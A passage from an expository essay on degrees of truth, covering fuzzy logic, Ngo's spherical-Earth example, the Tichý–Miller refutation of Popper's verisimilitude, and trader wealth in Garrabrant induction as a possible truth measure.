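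Fuzzy logic avoids this mistake by giving "all ravens are black" the degree of truth of its least true instance, perhaps 0.9 for the grey ravens but 0 if a single raven is magenta. But people don't talk as if one magenta raven made the generalisation completely false. "Most ravens are black", a two-valued statement about a proportion, expresses that case better.

*T-norm based fuzzy logics preserving degrees of truth* (Bou, Esteva and colleagues, 2008) describes logics designed to preserve partial truth, in which a conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise. These logics have to restrict modus ponens. If A is 0.7 true and B is 0.4 true, "if A then B" is also 0.7 true by Łukasiewicz's formula, so unrestricted modus ponens would lead from two premises that are 0.7 true to a conclusion that is 0.4 true. Suszko's reduction still applies to these logics, because one can choose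 any cut-off and assign 1 to the statements that reach it and 0 to the rest.

Chapman gives an example that is harder for both two-valued and graded truth. Officially, an ostrich licence lasts two years, but the local authority usually revokes it after a few months. Antonia more or less has a licence, which she applied for in her late sister's name to avoid a tax. No formula for combining "officially true" with "more or less true" could determine how true it is that her licence is valid for two years, because the answer depends on the law and on what officials do. A two-valued knowledge base could record what the document states, whose name is on it and how often the authority revokes licences. It would still need the legal rules to draw a conclusion, and someone would have to know which of these facts to include. Chapman grants that replacing a rough statement with exact ones works in some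 cases, but thinks that in practice it commonly produces nothing usable and often takes too much effort even when it succeeds.

### The Earth as a sphere

Ngo's example of a failed deduction uses a model, a structure that describes some part of the world. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. Together these statements entail that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which seems absurd because the Earth has mountains.

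About a year later, Ngo used this example against Wentworth's hidden variable. Someone who treats the vagueness of "sphere" as uncertainty might believe "the Earth is a sphere" to degree 0.8 or more. By the laws of probability, that person must believe the conclusion at least as strongly, although it is plainly false.

The same objection applies to fuzzy logic. If the premise about the Earth is 0.8 true and the definition is completely true, the conclusion is at least 0.8 true under every t-norm. Wentworth's point about units explains the example better than either. The distance from the Earth's centre to its surface varies by about half a percent, so both statements about the Earth are true to within 1% and false to within a metre. The conclusion seems worse than the premise because listeners tend to apply a stricter standard when they hear "every point".

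Ngo separates statements inside a model from judgments about the whole model. In the spherical model of the Earth, it is simply true that all points on the surface are equally far from the centre. The model as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat one, and is useful for astronomy but not for finding somewhere to ski. On this view, degrees of truth belong to models rather than to single statements. Some readers replied that a model can be written as statements. A computer program, for instance, is a list of bits, and "bit 37 is a 1" is true or false. But a true description of a program's bits doesn't show how well the program describes the world, which is what Ngo wants to grade.

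### How close is a false theory to the truth?

Science provides the best reason for wanting such a grade. Physicists know that Newton's mechanics is false, so a Bayesian must give it a probability of 0, and no number of correct predictions can raise that. *Solutions to problems with Bayesianism* argues against this because Newton's theory then has the same probability as a theory about fairies who make square circles, although Newton's is surely less wrong.

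The philosopher Karl Popper tried to define "less wrong" in the 1960s. Under Popper's definition, a theory is closer to the truth than its rival if it has all of the rival's true consequences and none but the rival's false ones, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this standard. Suppose theories S and T are both false, and S is supposed to be the better one:

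- If S has a true consequence *p* that T lacks, take any false consequence *f* of S. "*p* and *f*" is false, and it follows from S but not from T, so S has a false consequence that T lacks.
- If T has a false consequence *g* that S lacks, take any false consequence *f* of S. "If *f* then *g*" is true because *f* is false, and it follows from T but not from S, so T has a true consequence that S lacks.

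Either way, S fails the definition. Philosophers have proposed many other measures, but none has won general acceptance.

Machine learning measures how wrong a model is by its loss, a number anyone can calculate, but the loss depends on the test data. Newton's theory and Einstein's would score almost the same on cannonballs and tides, but clearly differ on the orbit of Mercury. A defender of two-valued statements would say that the loss should depend on the data. The statement "Newton's theory predicts the tides as well as Einstein's does" is true or false, and one can believe it strongly while giving Newton's whole theory a probability of 0. But such statements don't provide one overall figure for closeness to the truth, and there may not be one.

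In the same later comments, Ngo called most formal accounts of fuzzy truth values "pretty useless" and regretted having begun the essay with them when his main point was about models. He still thought it hard to avoid giving models something like degrees of truth, though he didn't know exactly how to do so.

### Wealth in a market of algorithms

Ngo proposed a possible source for those degrees in 2026, in *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology*. It is Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed for uncertainty about mathematics. A Garrabrant inductor isn't logically omniscient. It learns the consequences of statements gradually, through a simulated market:

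1. The market sells tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays one dollar if someone eventually proves the statement.
2. The traders are algorithms that run in a reasonable time (polynomial time, to be exact). The inductor adds them one after another, each with some starting money.
3. Every day, the inductor sets prices at which the traders as a group have almost nothing to gain. These prices are its degrees of belief.
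4. Traders who bet well become richer, and so have more influence on later prices.

Ngo suggests treating traders as something like scientific theories and their wealth as something like their degree of truth. Like theories, traders can specialise in one subject, new ones can join at any time, and several can be good at once. Prices remain degrees of belief in two-valued statements, and only the traders' wealth might measure degrees of truth.

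A market with two traders shows how wealth builds up. Suppose the first has $60 and believes a statement to degree 0.9, and the second has $40 and believes it to degree 0.4. If both bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If someone then proves the statement, each trader's wealth is multiplied by their belief divided by the price, which leaves the first with about $77 and the second with about $23.

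These are also the figures that Bayes' theorem gives for two hypotheses with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In this simple market, then, wealth behaves like a probability, which is evidence against using it to measure truth. Garrabrant's traders don't have to bet this way, or even have beliefs. Some profit when tickets on "A or B" cost less than tickets on A, without estimating how likely A is. Ngo hopes that the largest gains will eventually go to traders with good models, but hasn't shown that they will.

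Ngo himself stresses the difficulty that wealth is rivalrous, meaning that what one trader has, another can't have. If a mostly true theory's money is divided equally among ten slightly different versions of it, each version is still mostly true but has only a tenth of the money. Traders also earn most by betting against the majority, so a contrarian who is right about a few things may end up richer than a conformist who is right about more. Grouping similar traders raises the same problem for the groups. Ngo tentatively answers by asking what the grade is for. It might measure how far to trust a model over habit or intuition, and several models can deserve that trust at once.

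The market also doesn't reflect some of how theories develop. Scientists give a new theory some credit for explaining old evidence, but a trader earns nothing for it. A corrected version of a theory inherits much of the original's reputation. The market has no rule for this, though Ngo suggests that traders might donate money to their successors.

One reader of Ngo's proposal also objected that the starting money is arbitrary. Garrabrant's method has to give each trader some budget, but its guarantees hold for any list of traders in any computable order, so a trader's wealth depends partly on a choice unrelated to the world. The same problem arises in the two-trader market. If the first trader starts with $10 instead of $60, and the second with $90, the price is 0.45, and after the proof the first trader has $20 and the second $80. The first trader made the same correct forecast as before,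 but now has a quarter of the second's wealth instead of more than three times as much.
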